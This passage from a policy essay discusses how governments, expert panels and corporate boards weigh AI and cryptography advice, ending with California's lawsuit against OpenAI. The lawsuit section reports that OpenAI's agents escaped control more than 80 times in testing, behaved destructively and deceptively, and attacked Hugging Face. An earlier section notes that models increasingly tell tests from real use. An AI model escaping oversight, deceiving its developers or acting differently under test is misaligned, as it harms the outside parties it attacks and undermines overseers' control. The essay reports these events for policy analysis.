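The group found measures that make sense on either side of the dispute over SB 1047, though it did not resolve that dispute. In 2026, LeCun was still unworried about extinction, and Hinton and Bengio were still worried. The published reports will give the state early warning if Bengio is right, and if LeCun is right they will show little danger and will have cost the companies little. Meta had opposed SB 1047 but called SB 53 a positive step, and Anthropic, which had been lukewarm about the earlier bill, endorsed the new one.

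Agreement was possible partly because SB 53 leaves out the most disputed parts of SB 1047. It has no general duty to take reasonable care, compulsory audit or shutdown requirement, and it does not let the state stop a release when a company's report is alarming. People who disagreed in 2024 about whether the state should be able to intervene could use better information to have the same argument about OpenAI's release of GPT-6 Astra.

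Companies also write their own frameworks, so a duty to publish one is only as demanding as the company makes it. The framework OpenAI published for this purpose omits the company's promise to halt development of a Critical model. A legislature that adopts transparency as a compromise should decide in advance when it will review the disclosures and what would persuade it to go further. Otherwise a measure that one side accepted as a first step may become the whole policy.

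### The International AI Safety Report

The governments at Britain's AI Safety Summit in November 2023 agreed to support a shared review of the science, and Britain chose Bengio to chair it. He had publicly taken a side on AI risk, as Li had on regulation. The first full edition of the review appeared in January 2025. According to *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (Bommasani, 2025), 96 experts contributed, including an advisory panel whose members were nominated by 30 countries, the European Union, the United Nations and the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries.

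The advisers comment on drafts, but the independent experts have full discretion over the content. They may use research that has not passed peer review, which matters because companies publish much of the evidence themselves. Bommasani explains that the experts judge such work by its originality, its impact, and how openly it describes its methods, limitations and opposing views.

Where the experts disagree, the writers describe the competing positions. The 2025 edition found broad agreement that the AI of the time could not escape human control. For the next several years, it reported that some experts thought loss of control implausible, some thought it likely, and some thought it moderately likely but serious enough to deserve attention. The panel did not adopt Bengio's own fears as its finding. But the writers did not say how many experts held each view, so a minister could not tell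 whether a view belonged to half the field or to a few people.

A yearly report also goes out of date quickly. OpenAI announced striking test results for its o3 model in December 2024, after the writers had finished, and Bengio had to add a note about them. The team then published two shorter updates, one in October 2025 on capabilities and one in November on safeguards. The second full edition, with more than 100 contributors, followed in February 2026. It reported that models had become better at distinguishing tests from real use, which makes safety tests less informative. It could not cover the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, which happened months later.

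Governments have responded to the report mostly with statements rather than action. The report makes no policy recommendations, so a government can back it without committing itself to anything. The first edition was prepared for the Paris summit in February 2025, where the American vice-president, J.D. Vance, began his speech with "I'm not here this morning to talk about AI safety". The United States then declined to back the 2026 edition, as Bengio confirmed to *Time* magazine, although China and the European Union supported it.

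Nominating an adviser does not oblige a government to listen, even when the adviser has read every draft of a report. A government's refusal to back the report does not show that the report's evidence is wrong. The report has had a clearer influence through other experts. California's working group drew on the 2025 edition when it described the risks, and some of the group's recommendations became law.

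### Should experts aim for agreement?

Bommasani, who also helped lead the writing of California's report, argues that AI policy needs something more ambitious. He distinguishes between producing evidence, collecting it, and forming a scientific consensus, meaning general agreement among experts based on rigorous evidence accumulated over time. He thinks the International AI Safety Report collects evidence better than anyone else, but that no institution forms a scientific consensus. He wants NeurIPS to try. It is the largest AI research conference, and more than 16,000 people attended in 2024.

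An official who hears only from individual experts can find a famous one who supports what she already wanted to do. Turing Award winners Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun took opposite sides in the 2024 debate over SB 1047. A statement that both had worked on and accepted would be much harder to dismiss, even if it covered only a narrow point, such as which safety tests are worth requiring.

Panel members who must agree on a text may choose words vague enough for everyone to accept. Suppose five of a panel's ten members put the chance of a serious AI accident at 1% and the other five put it at 30%. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which Bommasani takes as his model, attaches probabilities to its wording so that readers know what it means, but its term "unlikely" covers anything from 0 to 33%. All ten members could therefore sign a statement that an accident is unlikely,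 although half of them think it 30 times as probable as the others do. A minister who would pay for a licensing scheme if the chance were above 5% could not tell from that statement whether to do so.

The IPCC's rules could expose such a split. Its authors meet repeatedly and try to reach agreement by argument rather than by vote. Bommasani writes that when they fail, they can set out alternative interpretations, and that the published record includes dissenting comments from authors and reviewers. Under the same rules, the ten advisers would report that five of them chose each figure and explain why. The minister could then ask what the two groups disagree about, perhaps whether safety tests work on a model that recognises them.

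The 2026 International AI Safety Report has a similar weakness in its account of the future. It says progress up to 2030 could plausibly slow, continue at its recent pace or speed up dramatically. Hardly anyone could object to that range, so it is little help to a government deciding how much to spend on preparing for rapid progress. Bengio's team could ask its contributors for probabilities, as the Forecasting Research Institute does with its panel, and print the answers beside the text without having to make them agree.

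Bommasani accepts that AI researchers disagree on many subjects and wants his pilot projects to feature debate and uncertainty prominently. His warning that parallel efforts may fragment a consensus is less convincing. If two separate panels reach the same conclusion, their agreement is better evidence than one panel's conclusion, as with Goldman's independent experts. If they disagree, the government learns that the conclusion may depend on who sits on the panel. He also acknowledges that NeurIPS relies heavily on AI industry money, though he thinks conflict-of-interest rules can manage the problem. A panel with other funding would be a useful check on the industry's influence.

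### Two weeks to assess a lattice attack

On 16 November 2026 Anthropic sent several cryptographers results about lattices, high-dimensional grids in which a secret is very hard to find without the right key. Most encryption on the internet relies on mathematical problems that a large quantum computer could solve. America's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has therefore approved replacements, including ML-KEM for exchanging secret keys and ML-DSA for digital signatures. Both use lattices with a repeating algebraic structure, which makes them more efficient but may give an attacker something to exploit.

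The cryptographers published their conclusions on 30 November in CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026). The group had 21 members, according to Newsroom America's *Anthropic Reports Advance in Lattice Cryptography, Says Current Security Systems Unaffected* (2026). It found that Anthropic's main result, a new quantum attack on structured lattices, was a real theoretical advance but no practical threat to the two standards.

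The advance concerns how fast the number of operations an attack needs grows with n, the size of each structured component. If an attack needs 2ⁿ operations, doubling n from 256 to 512 raises the number from 2²⁵⁶ to 2⁵¹². Anthropic's attack needs a "quasi-polynomial" number of operations, which grows much more slowly. In a simple case, where the number is n raised to the power log₂ n, the same doubling raises it only from 2⁶⁴ to 2⁸¹. Making n larger would therefore add much less security than cryptographers had believed.

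These formulas leave out constant factors, which are enormous in the real attack. CIRG estimated that even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations would be far too few to break the smallest version of either standard. Older attacks need much less computation, and even those are far from practical. The new attack's advantage also appears only as n grows, whereas both standards keep n fixed at 256 and gain security by adding more components.

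The group expected researchers to improve the attack soon. It said the main question was whether those improvements would make real systems easier to break, which gives officials something definite to watch. *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* (Ryan, 2026), a separate analysis for the security firm Trail of Bits, also concluded that the results did not break lattice-based cryptography. Anthropic said the results had lowered its long-term confidence in structured lattices.

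Two weeks was enough because the question was narrow and the group could read the whole argument. The experts also had a common measure, the number of operations an attack needs. A panel asked to decide whether OpenAI had built AGI would have had no such measure. CIRG published one text with no names, votes or dissent, so readers cannot tell whether all 21 members were equally confident or whether some were close to advising against structured lattices.

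The group's recommendations go beyond mathematics. It advised organisations to keep moving to the new standards, because a quantum computer could break the old systems with far fewer resources. That advice follows fairly directly from the estimates of the resources needed. The group also wanted NIST to approve a wider variety of systems "even at some cost in efficiency". Cryptographers can estimate the loss of efficiency, but a telephone company and a defence ministry may reasonably disagree about how much speed to give up for protection against an attack nobody has found.

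NIST responded within days. Its statement of 3 December reported that it had assessed Anthropic's results and remained confident in its new standards (NIST, 2026). It then told organisations to "aggressively accelerate" their move to them. NIST's confidence in the standards was a technical judgement, but the pace it urged was a policy judgement, because a hurried change can itself put important systems out of action. Christopher Soghoian, an independent security expert, warns of this risk in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (2026) and would prefer a planned migration with time for testing.

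### Findings that outsiders could not check

The government's urgency had another cause. On 2 December, the National Security Agency (NSA) and two other federal agencies announced that AI companies had privately disclosed discoveries affecting some of the encryption now in use. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) quotes the agencies' assessment that these discoveries did not present "an immediate and widespread threat". In a separate notice that day, the NSA urged operators of classified and military networks to switch immediately, and described the discoveries and quantum computing together as a "significant threat".

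These discoveries are unrelated to the lattice papers, so CIRG's verdict does not cover them. NIST expressed confidence about the results Anthropic had reported, but Soghoian points out that NIST did not name a vulnerable algorithm in its statement and did not appear to address the private findings. Officials and companies asked everyone else to accept their conclusion without seeing the evidence.

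Outsiders began to guess. Soghoian collected their attempts:

- Matthew Prince, the chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, had received a briefing. He advised people to assume that both RSA and elliptic curves, the two main methods of protecting web traffic, were affected.
- Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a widely used encryption library, inferred from the NSA's advice that someone might have found an attack on common elliptic curves that needs no quantum computer.
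- Rob Joyce, formerly of the NSA, thought people were reading too much into the warnings.

In *NSA Urging Rapid Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2026), the cryptographer Bruce Schneier wrote that the NSA's advice surprised him because the replacement algorithms are relatively new. He could not properly weigh that drawback without knowing how badly the old algorithms had failed. According to Soghoian, the experts who knew had promised secrecy and would risk losing access to further information if they spoke.

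Officials had good reason to withhold the details, since an attacker could use them before anyone had replaced the weak systems. But they could have published a review without revealing the attack. A group like CIRG could read the findings under a promise of secrecy, then publish its members' names, how quickly each kind of system needs replacing, and how many members disagreed. In a related proposal, Soghoian suggests that the government brief cryptographers and let them speak, and that NIST rather than the NSA speak for the government publicly.

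### The reported request to pause

In early December, *The New York Times* reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research. According to Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), sources told Reuters that the NSA had also asked Google, and that Google had almost stopped such work in November. One source said Anthropic had been in a "holding pattern" since October. In *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, VandeHei (2026) also reports the request but found it unclear whether every company had complied. Anthropic published its lattice papers during this period, though it could have stopped new work and released results it already had.

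The NSA disputed the reports on 8 December, saying it was not slowing AI, according to *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026). That statement could be true even if the agency had asked for a pause in one field, so it does not settle what happened.

The reason, according to VandeHei, was that intelligence officials feared China would steal the companies' work on cracking encryption. He writes that the companies had not succeeded but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. Geo News reported that the NSA was also considering permanent rules that would require AI industry researchers to have security clearances for sensitive work on codes and give the agency a first look at important findings.

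It was unclear whether these would be legal requirements or who would enforce them. A request has no formal force, but after the export-control order of June 2026, an AI company had reason to think that refusing could harm its business. VandeHei compares the NSA's wider role in checking unreleased models to "a secret regulatory regime", though he thinks its handling of encryption looks like sensible planning. Nobody has publicly explained the request or accepted responsibility for it.

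The companies answered on 5 December with a joint statement, published by Anthropic (2026). They confirmed that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some current encryption and had promptly told the government. They had restricted access to the findings, would not publish their methods, and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping develop new attacks. They also planned to move their own systems to the new standards by the middle of 2027, several years early. They announced no pause and defended the research, arguing that finding weaknesses early gives defenders time to act.

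Altman sounded more willing to defer to the government. On a podcast that aired the next day, he said the government was right to decide how such sensitive work happened and "who sees what when", Geo News reported. His position is compatible with the joint statement if officials only control who learns of a discovery, but not if they can also stop companies from looking for one.

Shafi Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award for her work on the foundations of cryptography, supports careful disclosure, including delays while people repair their systems, but opposes slowing discovery itself (Goldwasser 2026, *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*). She argues that people come to trust encryption because it survives attempts to break it, and that nobody can assume a mathematical discovery will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. She co-founded a company that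 sells encryption products, so she has a commercial interest in confidence in the field. However, her argument does not depend on anyone trusting her, because other cryptographers can check its premises.

The companies cited her article in their statement. Soghoian went further, telling Reuters that foreign companies would do the research Americans could not and that "there is no way to maintain a monopoly over math". One of Reuters' sources said the pause had already delayed Anthropic by nearly two months, and that some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones. If both figures are right and a general lead in AI carries over to cryptography, a Chinese company that kept working would have closed about two-thirds of the gap.

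The NSA could still be right despite that calculation, because if spies can copy a discovery soon after an American model makes it, continuing the research could help China more than a pause would. The case for a pause is strongest where theft is easy and independent discovery is hard. It is weakest for the flaws the companies have already found, because stopping further work does not protect systems that still contain them. Restricting access and replacing the old encryption would help with those flaws.

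Cryptographers can estimate how hard it would be for someone else to find the same weakness. Intelligence officials know more about the risk of theft, and engineers know how fast they can replace old systems. None of them has special authority to decide how much danger from undiscovered flaws the public should accept to keep a rival from learning about them. CIRG did not assess that question. It had urged AI companies to work with cryptographers and share what they tried, including which systems resisted attack. A long pause would leave the companies much less to share.

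The NSA also has a conflict of interest in judging its own request, because it both protects American communications and breaks into foreign ones, and a secret weakness can help it break in. The White House could ask cleared cryptographers from outside the agency to estimate how soon others will find the same flaws. It could then decide on a pause itself, set an end date and explain the decision publicly without describing the flaws.

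## Company directors: what they know and what the law expects

Most companies have no panel of independent experts to consult when they decide whether to buy AI and what to use it for. Their directors hear from suppliers, consultants and the chief executive, who may all want the purchase to go ahead. If the purchase goes badly, shareholders can ask a court to decide whether the directors took enough care.

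### What chief executives think of their boards

In March 2026 the Boston Consulting Group (BCG) surveyed 351 chief executives and 274 directors of companies with revenue of at least $100 million a year. BCG's *CEOs and Boards Are Aligned on AI in Theory* (2026) reports that 61% of the chief executives thought their boards were rushing AI transformation, and nearly 40% said their boards lacked an informed view of how AI was changing growth strategy. But 75% of the directors rated their own understanding of AI as level with their peers' or ahead of it.

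That 75% combines 45% who said they were level with their peers and only 30% who said they were ahead. Another 23% thought they were behind. The figure also measures rank rather than knowledge. If no director in an industry understood how language models fail, all of them could truthfully say they were level with their peers.

BCG suggests that ignorance about AI makes boards impatient. Among directors who were uncertain of their AI knowledge, 40% thought their company was moving too slowly and another 40% thought its pace was inconsistent. But only 2% of the 274 directors, about five people, were uncertain, so each 40% is probably two directors. BCG also reports in its text that more than a third of chief executives think their board overestimates what AI can replace, but a caption on its website puts the share at 63%. The higher figure may include those who neither agreed nor disagreed.

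The survey questioned chief executives and directors as separate groups, so the chief executives who called their boards rash may not have been describing any of the directors surveyed. They were also responding to a statement, supplied by the survey, that their board was rushing, and people tend to agree with statements put to them this way. BCG sells AI advice to companies like these and gains if they decide they need help. The Next Web's *Most CEOs think their boards are rushing AI* adds that BCG did not test who was right. Some of these boards may have good reason to hurry a slow chief executive.

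Julie Bedard of BCG recommends that chief executives personally teach their boards about AI. The Next Web points out that a board whose knowledge comes mainly from the chief executive is poorly placed to judge that executive's AI strategy. OpenAI's outside directors depended on management in much the same way in 2023. A company could instead hire a teacher with nothing to sell to instruct the directors and the chief executive together.

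### Expert directors, committees and chief AI officers

About 80% of both groups in BCG's survey wanted new directors to show they understood how AI could reshape their industry. Fewer than 10% of either group thought a chief AI officer, an executive in charge of a company's use of AI, should lead AI strategy. The chief executive most often leads it, and 47% of chief executives said they set AI strategy themselves, although only 26% thought they should.

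Figures from elsewhere mostly count what companies disclose. In December 2025 an advisory committee to the Securities and Exchange Commission, the American markets regulator, noted that just 15% of S&P 500 companies disclosed board oversight of AI, according to *Board Fiduciary Duty in the AI Era*. About 60% considered AI a material risk. The share of boards that actually oversee AI could be higher or lower, because a board can oversee AI without disclosing it and a company can disclose a committee that rarely discusses it.

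These figures don't show whether an expert director, a committee or a chief AI officer changes what a company does. Comparing profits at companies with and without them would not settle the question, because successful technology companies attract such people more easily. A list of decisions they changed would be better evidence. Zico Kolter's testimony that OpenAI's safety committee twice formally requested a delay is evidence of this kind, though it comes from a company that builds AI rather than one that buys it.

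Boeing is a less encouraging example from outside AI. Its board created an aerospace safety committee after the 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, as the law firm Wachtell Lipton (2026) recounts, but in January 2024 a door plug still blew out of a Boeing jet in mid-air. The committee may have prevented other accidents, though nobody can count them. To check whether its own AI committee is useful, a board can list every proposal the committee changed, delayed or stopped, and should ask why if the list is still empty after two years.

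### How Delaware judges a decision

Many large American companies incorporate in Delaware, so Delaware law governs their directors' duties wherever the business operates. Directors owe the company a fiduciary duty, a legal duty to act with care and loyalty. A shareholder who challenges a board decision has to overcome the business judgment rule. *The Delaware Way*, a guide on the state's website, explains that under this rule a court will not second-guess even an unwise decision if most of the directors had no conflicting interest and they acted with due care and in good faith. Directors need to consider only the information that matters to the decision, but they should examine it critically. To prove a lack of care, the shareholder must normally show gross negligence, a drastic departure from what a careful director would do.

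The rule exists because shareholders want directors to take worthwhile risks. Suppose an AI project has a 60% chance of gaining $500 million and a 40% chance of losing $300 million. Its expected value is a gain of $180 million (0.6 × 500 − 0.4 × 300), so shareholders who own shares in many companies would want it. But a director would vote against it if she would gain little from its success and could lose her house if it failed. For the same reason, Delaware lets a company's charter free directors from paying damages for carelessness, though not for disloyalty. Most large companies' charters do this.

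Section 141(e) of Delaware's *General Corporation Law* makes directors "fully protected" when they rely in good faith on the company's records or on reports from its officers, employees and board committees. They are also protected when they rely in good faith on an outside adviser chosen with reasonable care on the company's behalf, if they reasonably believe the subject is within that adviser's expertise. The section does not require the experts to agree, or the directors to follow the majority.

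Section 141(e) does not mention AI systems. Pierluigi Matera notes on the CLS Blue Sky Blog (2026) that public companies increasingly use AI for work that boards rely on, such as compliance monitoring. But a chatbot is not an officer or an employee, and the law does not ordinarily treat it as a person. A director who asks one to choose between two experts should not count on the section's protection. She would be safer relying on a named employee who has checked the chatbot's reasoning.

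Directors who rely on what others tell them can still be found negligent if they ask too few questions. In *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985), the directors of Trans Union, a railcar-leasing company, approved its sale at $55 a share after a two-hour meeting. They relied mainly on a 20-minute talk by the chief executive, Jerome Van Gorkom, who had suggested the price. They had no valuation of the company and had not read the merger agreement. The price was far above the shares' market price, but Delaware's Supreme Court found the directors grossly negligent. It held that the talk was not a report they could rely on, because Van Gorkom knew little about the agreement and nobody asked how he had arrived at $55. A board that approves an AI system after a supplier's demonstration, without asking how the supplier measured its accuracy, takes a similar risk.

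Directors can also ask an expert and still miss the main point. Michael Ovitz left Disney after 14 months as its president with a payoff that shareholders valued at about $140 million. The board had consulted a pay expert, who later said that nobody had added up what an early departure would cost. In *Brehm v. Eisner* (2000), the Supreme Court agreed that the shareholders' complaint was inadequate but let them try again, and the directors eventually won at trial. The court also listed ways to defeat a director's reliance on an expert. A shareholder can show, for example, that:

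- the directors did not in fact rely on the expert;
- they could not reasonably have thought the subject was within the expert's competence;
- they chose the expert carelessly;
- they overlooked something so important and obvious that missing it was grossly negligent, whatever the expert had advised.

Boards are especially likely to misjudge an expert's competence when they buy AI. A machine-learning researcher can measure how often a model makes mistakes in a test, but someone else has to judge whether customers will forgive those mistakes or a regulator will punish them.

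### The duty to keep watching

Directors can also breach their duty without deciding anything. In *Caremark* (1996), Chancellor William Allen of Delaware's Court of Chancery wrote that directors must try in good faith to set up a system that brings them information about legal compliance and other important matters. Later decisions settled that directors are liable if they make no such effort, or if they have a system and consciously ignore the information it provides. *Duty of Oversight* (2026) notes that Allen called this claim "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law" for a plaintiff. The shareholder must prove bad faith, but bad faith counts as disloyalty, so a charter clause that excuses carelessness does not protect directors.

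*Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) showed that such a claim can succeed at the first stage. Ice cream from Blue Bell Creameries caused a listeria outbreak that killed three people. Managers had received warnings, but the board had no food safety committee and no rule requiring managers to report such problems, and its minutes showed no regular discussion of food safety. The Delaware Supreme Court let the shareholders' claim go ahead. Blue Bell sold little except ice cream, so food safety was central to its business. The law firm Akerman's *Operational AI Washing* applies the same idea to AI and concludes that boards cannot remain passive about a "mission-critical" risk. At a bank, AI that decides who gets a loan may well be such a risk, but AI that drafts marketing emails is unlikely to be.

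The Boeing decision of 13 August 2026 shows how well a working system protects directors. After the door plug accident, shareholders argued that the many reports the board had received about manufacturing problems were red flags. Justice Morgan Zurn dismissed the claim, agreeing with Boeing that "if everything is a red flag, then nothing is". *Delaware Court of Chancery Reinforces Limits on Oversight Liability*, by Nelles, Traps and colleagues, explains that she treated reports of problems that were being investigated and fixed as "yellow flags" at most, and possibly as signs that the system worked. Their law firm represented Boeing and its directors. *Delaware Court Dismisses Boeing Caremark Claims* (2026), by another law firm, Debevoise, says that a red flag must clearly signal that the company is breaking the law or heading for serious damage. It must also relate closely to the harm that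 follows, and the directors must consciously ignore it.

Blue Bell's directors were in trouble because they had received so little information, while Boeing's won partly because they had received so much. Boards therefore have a strong reason to ask for bad news but less reason to use it well, since the court did not have to decide whether the reports had made Boeing's aircraft safer.

Nobody yet knows how Delaware courts will apply these rules to AI. As of May, no Delaware court had decided an oversight claim about AI risk, according to *How Del. Courts Will Likely Evaluate AI Oversight Claims* (Bongiorno, Perla and Lewis, 2026). A shareholder suit in California federal court accuses Alphabet's board of ignoring signs that Google was training its models unlawfully on creative works, images and voiceprints, according to Law360's *Alphabet Board Accused Of Ignoring 'Blazing Red' AI Flags*.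 The nearest precedents are about other regulated risks. In September 2025, the Court of Chancery let most of a claim proceed that former directors and officers of the drug company Teligent had set up no system for overseeing compliance with federal drug rules, as Jenner & Block's *Delaware Court Denies Dismissal of Caremark Oversight Claims in Teligent Case* reports.

### Directors with a public purpose

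Delaware Code's *Duties of directors* (2024) requires directors of a public benefit corporation, such as Anthropic or OpenAI's business, to balance profit, a public purpose, and the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects.

This duty gives directors more freedom without making them answer to the public. Only shareholders can sue to enforce it, so people harmed by the company cannot sue unless they own shares. Delaware Code's *Suits to enforce the requirements of § 365(a) of this title* requires the shareholders who sue to own together at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, shares worth at least $2 million if that is less. At Anthropic's offering price of $83, $2 million is about 24,100 shares.

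Courts have said little about how to strike the balance, and the law firm Weil's *Delaware Public Benefit Corporations* describes the case law as scarce. In July 2026, in *Drakes Landing*, the Court of Chancery decided for the first time that it could not judge the sale of a public benefit corporation by whether the directors had sought the highest price, according to Cooley's *Court Holds Revlon Duties Don't Apply to PBC in Change-of-Control Transaction* (2026). By the same logic, a director who believes an expert's warning that a profitable AI system would harm customers can more easily justify turning it down. But a director who believes an expert who disagrees can approve the system and say that she weighed the customers' interests too.

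### An insurer that followed the wrong expert

Suppose the board of a listed Delaware insurer is deciding whether to let AI agents accept or reject household claims without a person checking. Its risk committee hires two experts, an optimist and a sceptic. The optimist has tested the agents on 20,000 past claims and expects them to make fewer mistakes than the insurer's staff. The sceptic replies that a disaster produces claims unlike most of those in the test. She recommends a six-month trial, costing $40 million, in which staff check every rejection.

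The directors read both reports and have each expert answer the other. They then vote for a full launch, and the minutes record the sceptic's advice and the directors' reasons for not taking it. After a hurricane, the agents reject thousands of valid claims. The insurer pays $300 million in compensation and penalties, and shareholders sue the directors to recover the money for the company.

The directors would very probably win. They had no personal interest in the purchase, chose both experts with care, and considered the main objection. Section 141(e) lets them rely on the optimist even though he turned out to be wrong. If the trial would have prevented the whole loss, it was worth paying for if the chance of such a failure was above about 13% (40 ÷ 300). A careful board would have made that calculation, but a court will not redo it for directors who informed themselves and acted in good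 faith.

**No record of the dissent.** The directors have the same discussion, but the minutes record only that they "received expert advice". They have still done their duty, but it is harder to show. Shareholders can ask to inspect a company's minutes before they sue, and at the first stage of a case the court draws reasonable inferences in their favour. In *Marchand*, Blue Bell's minutes recorded no board discussion of food safety, and the court inferred that there had been none. The insurer's shareholders could likewise argue that the board never heard the sceptic's objection. A claim for damages would probably still fail if the charter excuses carelessness. Otherwise, the directors may have to testify years later about a meeting they only half remember.

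**An adviser with a stake.** Suppose the minutes are complete, but the supplier of the agents had promised the optimist $2 million if the insurer signed. If the committee asked him about conflicts and he lied, the directors could still say they chose him with reasonable care. If nobody asked, shareholders could argue, on one of the grounds in *Brehm*, that the directors chose him carelessly. If the directors knew about the promise, they would have to explain why they trusted his test without having anyone repeat it.

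The adviser may have to pay as well. In *Rural Metro* (2014), a case about the sale of an ambulance company, the Court of Chancery held the seller's bank liable for its part in the directors' breach of duty. The bank had hoped to earn fees by lending to the buyer. It eventually had to pay about $76 million. Skadden (2014), another law firm, thought the ruling also showed that section 141(e) does not fully protect conscientious directors.

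A director's stake in the supplier is more serious than an adviser's. If most of the insurer's directors owned shares in the supplier, they would lose the protection of the business judgment rule and would generally have to prove that the deal was fair to the insurer. They might also be unable to rely on the optimist's report. *Reinterpreting Section 141(e) of Delaware's General Corporation Law* criticises the Court of Chancery for limiting the section's protection to disinterested directors in duty-of-care cases.

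**An ignored warning.** Nobody has a stake and the minutes are complete. But three months after the launch, the head of compliance reports to the board that the agents are rejecting valid claims in breach of state insurance law. The directors read her report, ask no questions and leave the agents running because they are saving money. Of the three changes, this one puts the directors in the most danger. The sceptic had given them a disputed forecast, which they were free to reject, but the head of compliance has told them about a violation that is already happening. Evidence that they knowingly let it continue would support a finding of bad faith, which neither section 141(e) nor a charter clause excuses. If they had ordered a repair that failed, they would be in much the same position as Boeing's directors.

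A board that wants only legal safety could hire a sceptic whose advice it never intends to follow, then record a careful discussion in its minutes. Delaware's courts would have trouble distinguishing that board from one that listened to the sceptic. Directors can make the exercise more honest by also recording what result would lead them to stop the agents and the date they will check for it. The insurer's board, for example, could have required staff to review a sample of rejected claims after the first big storm, for far less than a full trial would have cost.

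### California's suit against OpenAI

Shareholders' claims protect the company's money but do little for outsiders whom the company harms. On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on behalf of the public over its agents' attack on Hugging Face in July.

In his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, California Attorney General Bonta calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". He alleges that OpenAI knew its models could behave destructively and deceptively, but tested them without safeguards that it builds into its public models, in a flawed environment and without proper oversight. He also alleges that OpenAI "ignored or missed" signs in the weeks before the attack that agents had escaped, and that it has since admitted that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

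Testers may have to remove some safeguards to find out what a model can do, so missing safeguards prove little by themselves. The earlier escapes are stronger evidence. OpenAI already had experts' forecasts that agents might break out, and the escapes gave it examples. A company that keeps testing in the same way after that will find it harder to call the next escape a surprise.

*California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* (Stanciuc, 2026) explains the state's two legal claims, that OpenAI created a public nuisance and that it broke California's Unfair Competition Law by misleading people about its testing. Attorney General Bonta wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices, give up the profits it made from them, and pay penalties of $2,500 per violation. The total depends on what counts as a violation. It would be $200,000, a negligible sum for OpenAI,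 if each of 80 incidents counted once, but $2.5 billion if the court counted a million users who each read a misleading statement.

OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri said the suit appeared to single the company out over a challenge "identified by every major AI lab", according to The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026). This is a poor answer on foreseeability, because if every major lab has identified the problem, OpenAI could have expected it too. It may still be a fair complaint about whom California chose to sue.

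Pusateri also said that OpenAI had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and would keep working constructively with the attorney general, as Associated Press' *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026) reports. Bonta's office served OpenAI with a subpoena on 29 September, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026). Bonta disputes how cooperative the company has been, saying that it answered his subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted messages.

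The case differs from a shareholder's claim in almost every respect:

| | California's suit | A shareholder's claim for the company |
|---|---|---|
| Who sues | The state, for the public | Shareholders, on the company's behalf |
| Whom they sue | The OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC | Individual directors or officers |
| Harm | Danger to the public and misleading statements | The company's own losses |
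| What they must prove | A public nuisance or an unfair business practice | Gross negligence or, if the charter excuses carelessness, disloyalty or bad faith |
| Who receives the money | Mainly public authorities | The company |

California has not named any director as a defendant, so it does not have to show what any director knew. It can allege that OpenAI "ignored or missed" the signs without saying which. In a claim against a director, the difference could decide the case, because consciously ignoring a red flag is bad faith, while missing one is at worst carelessness. OpenAI also cannot defend itself by showing that its board relied on good experts, since section 141(e) protects directors, not companies.

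If OpenAI loses, its shareholders could try to recover the cost from the directors. They would first need to find out whether anyone told the board's safety committee about the earlier escapes. If someone did, the case would depend on how the committee responded. If nobody did, the shareholders could compare OpenAI's board to Blue Bell's, and the directors would answer that OpenAI's board had a safety committee and Blue Bell's did not.
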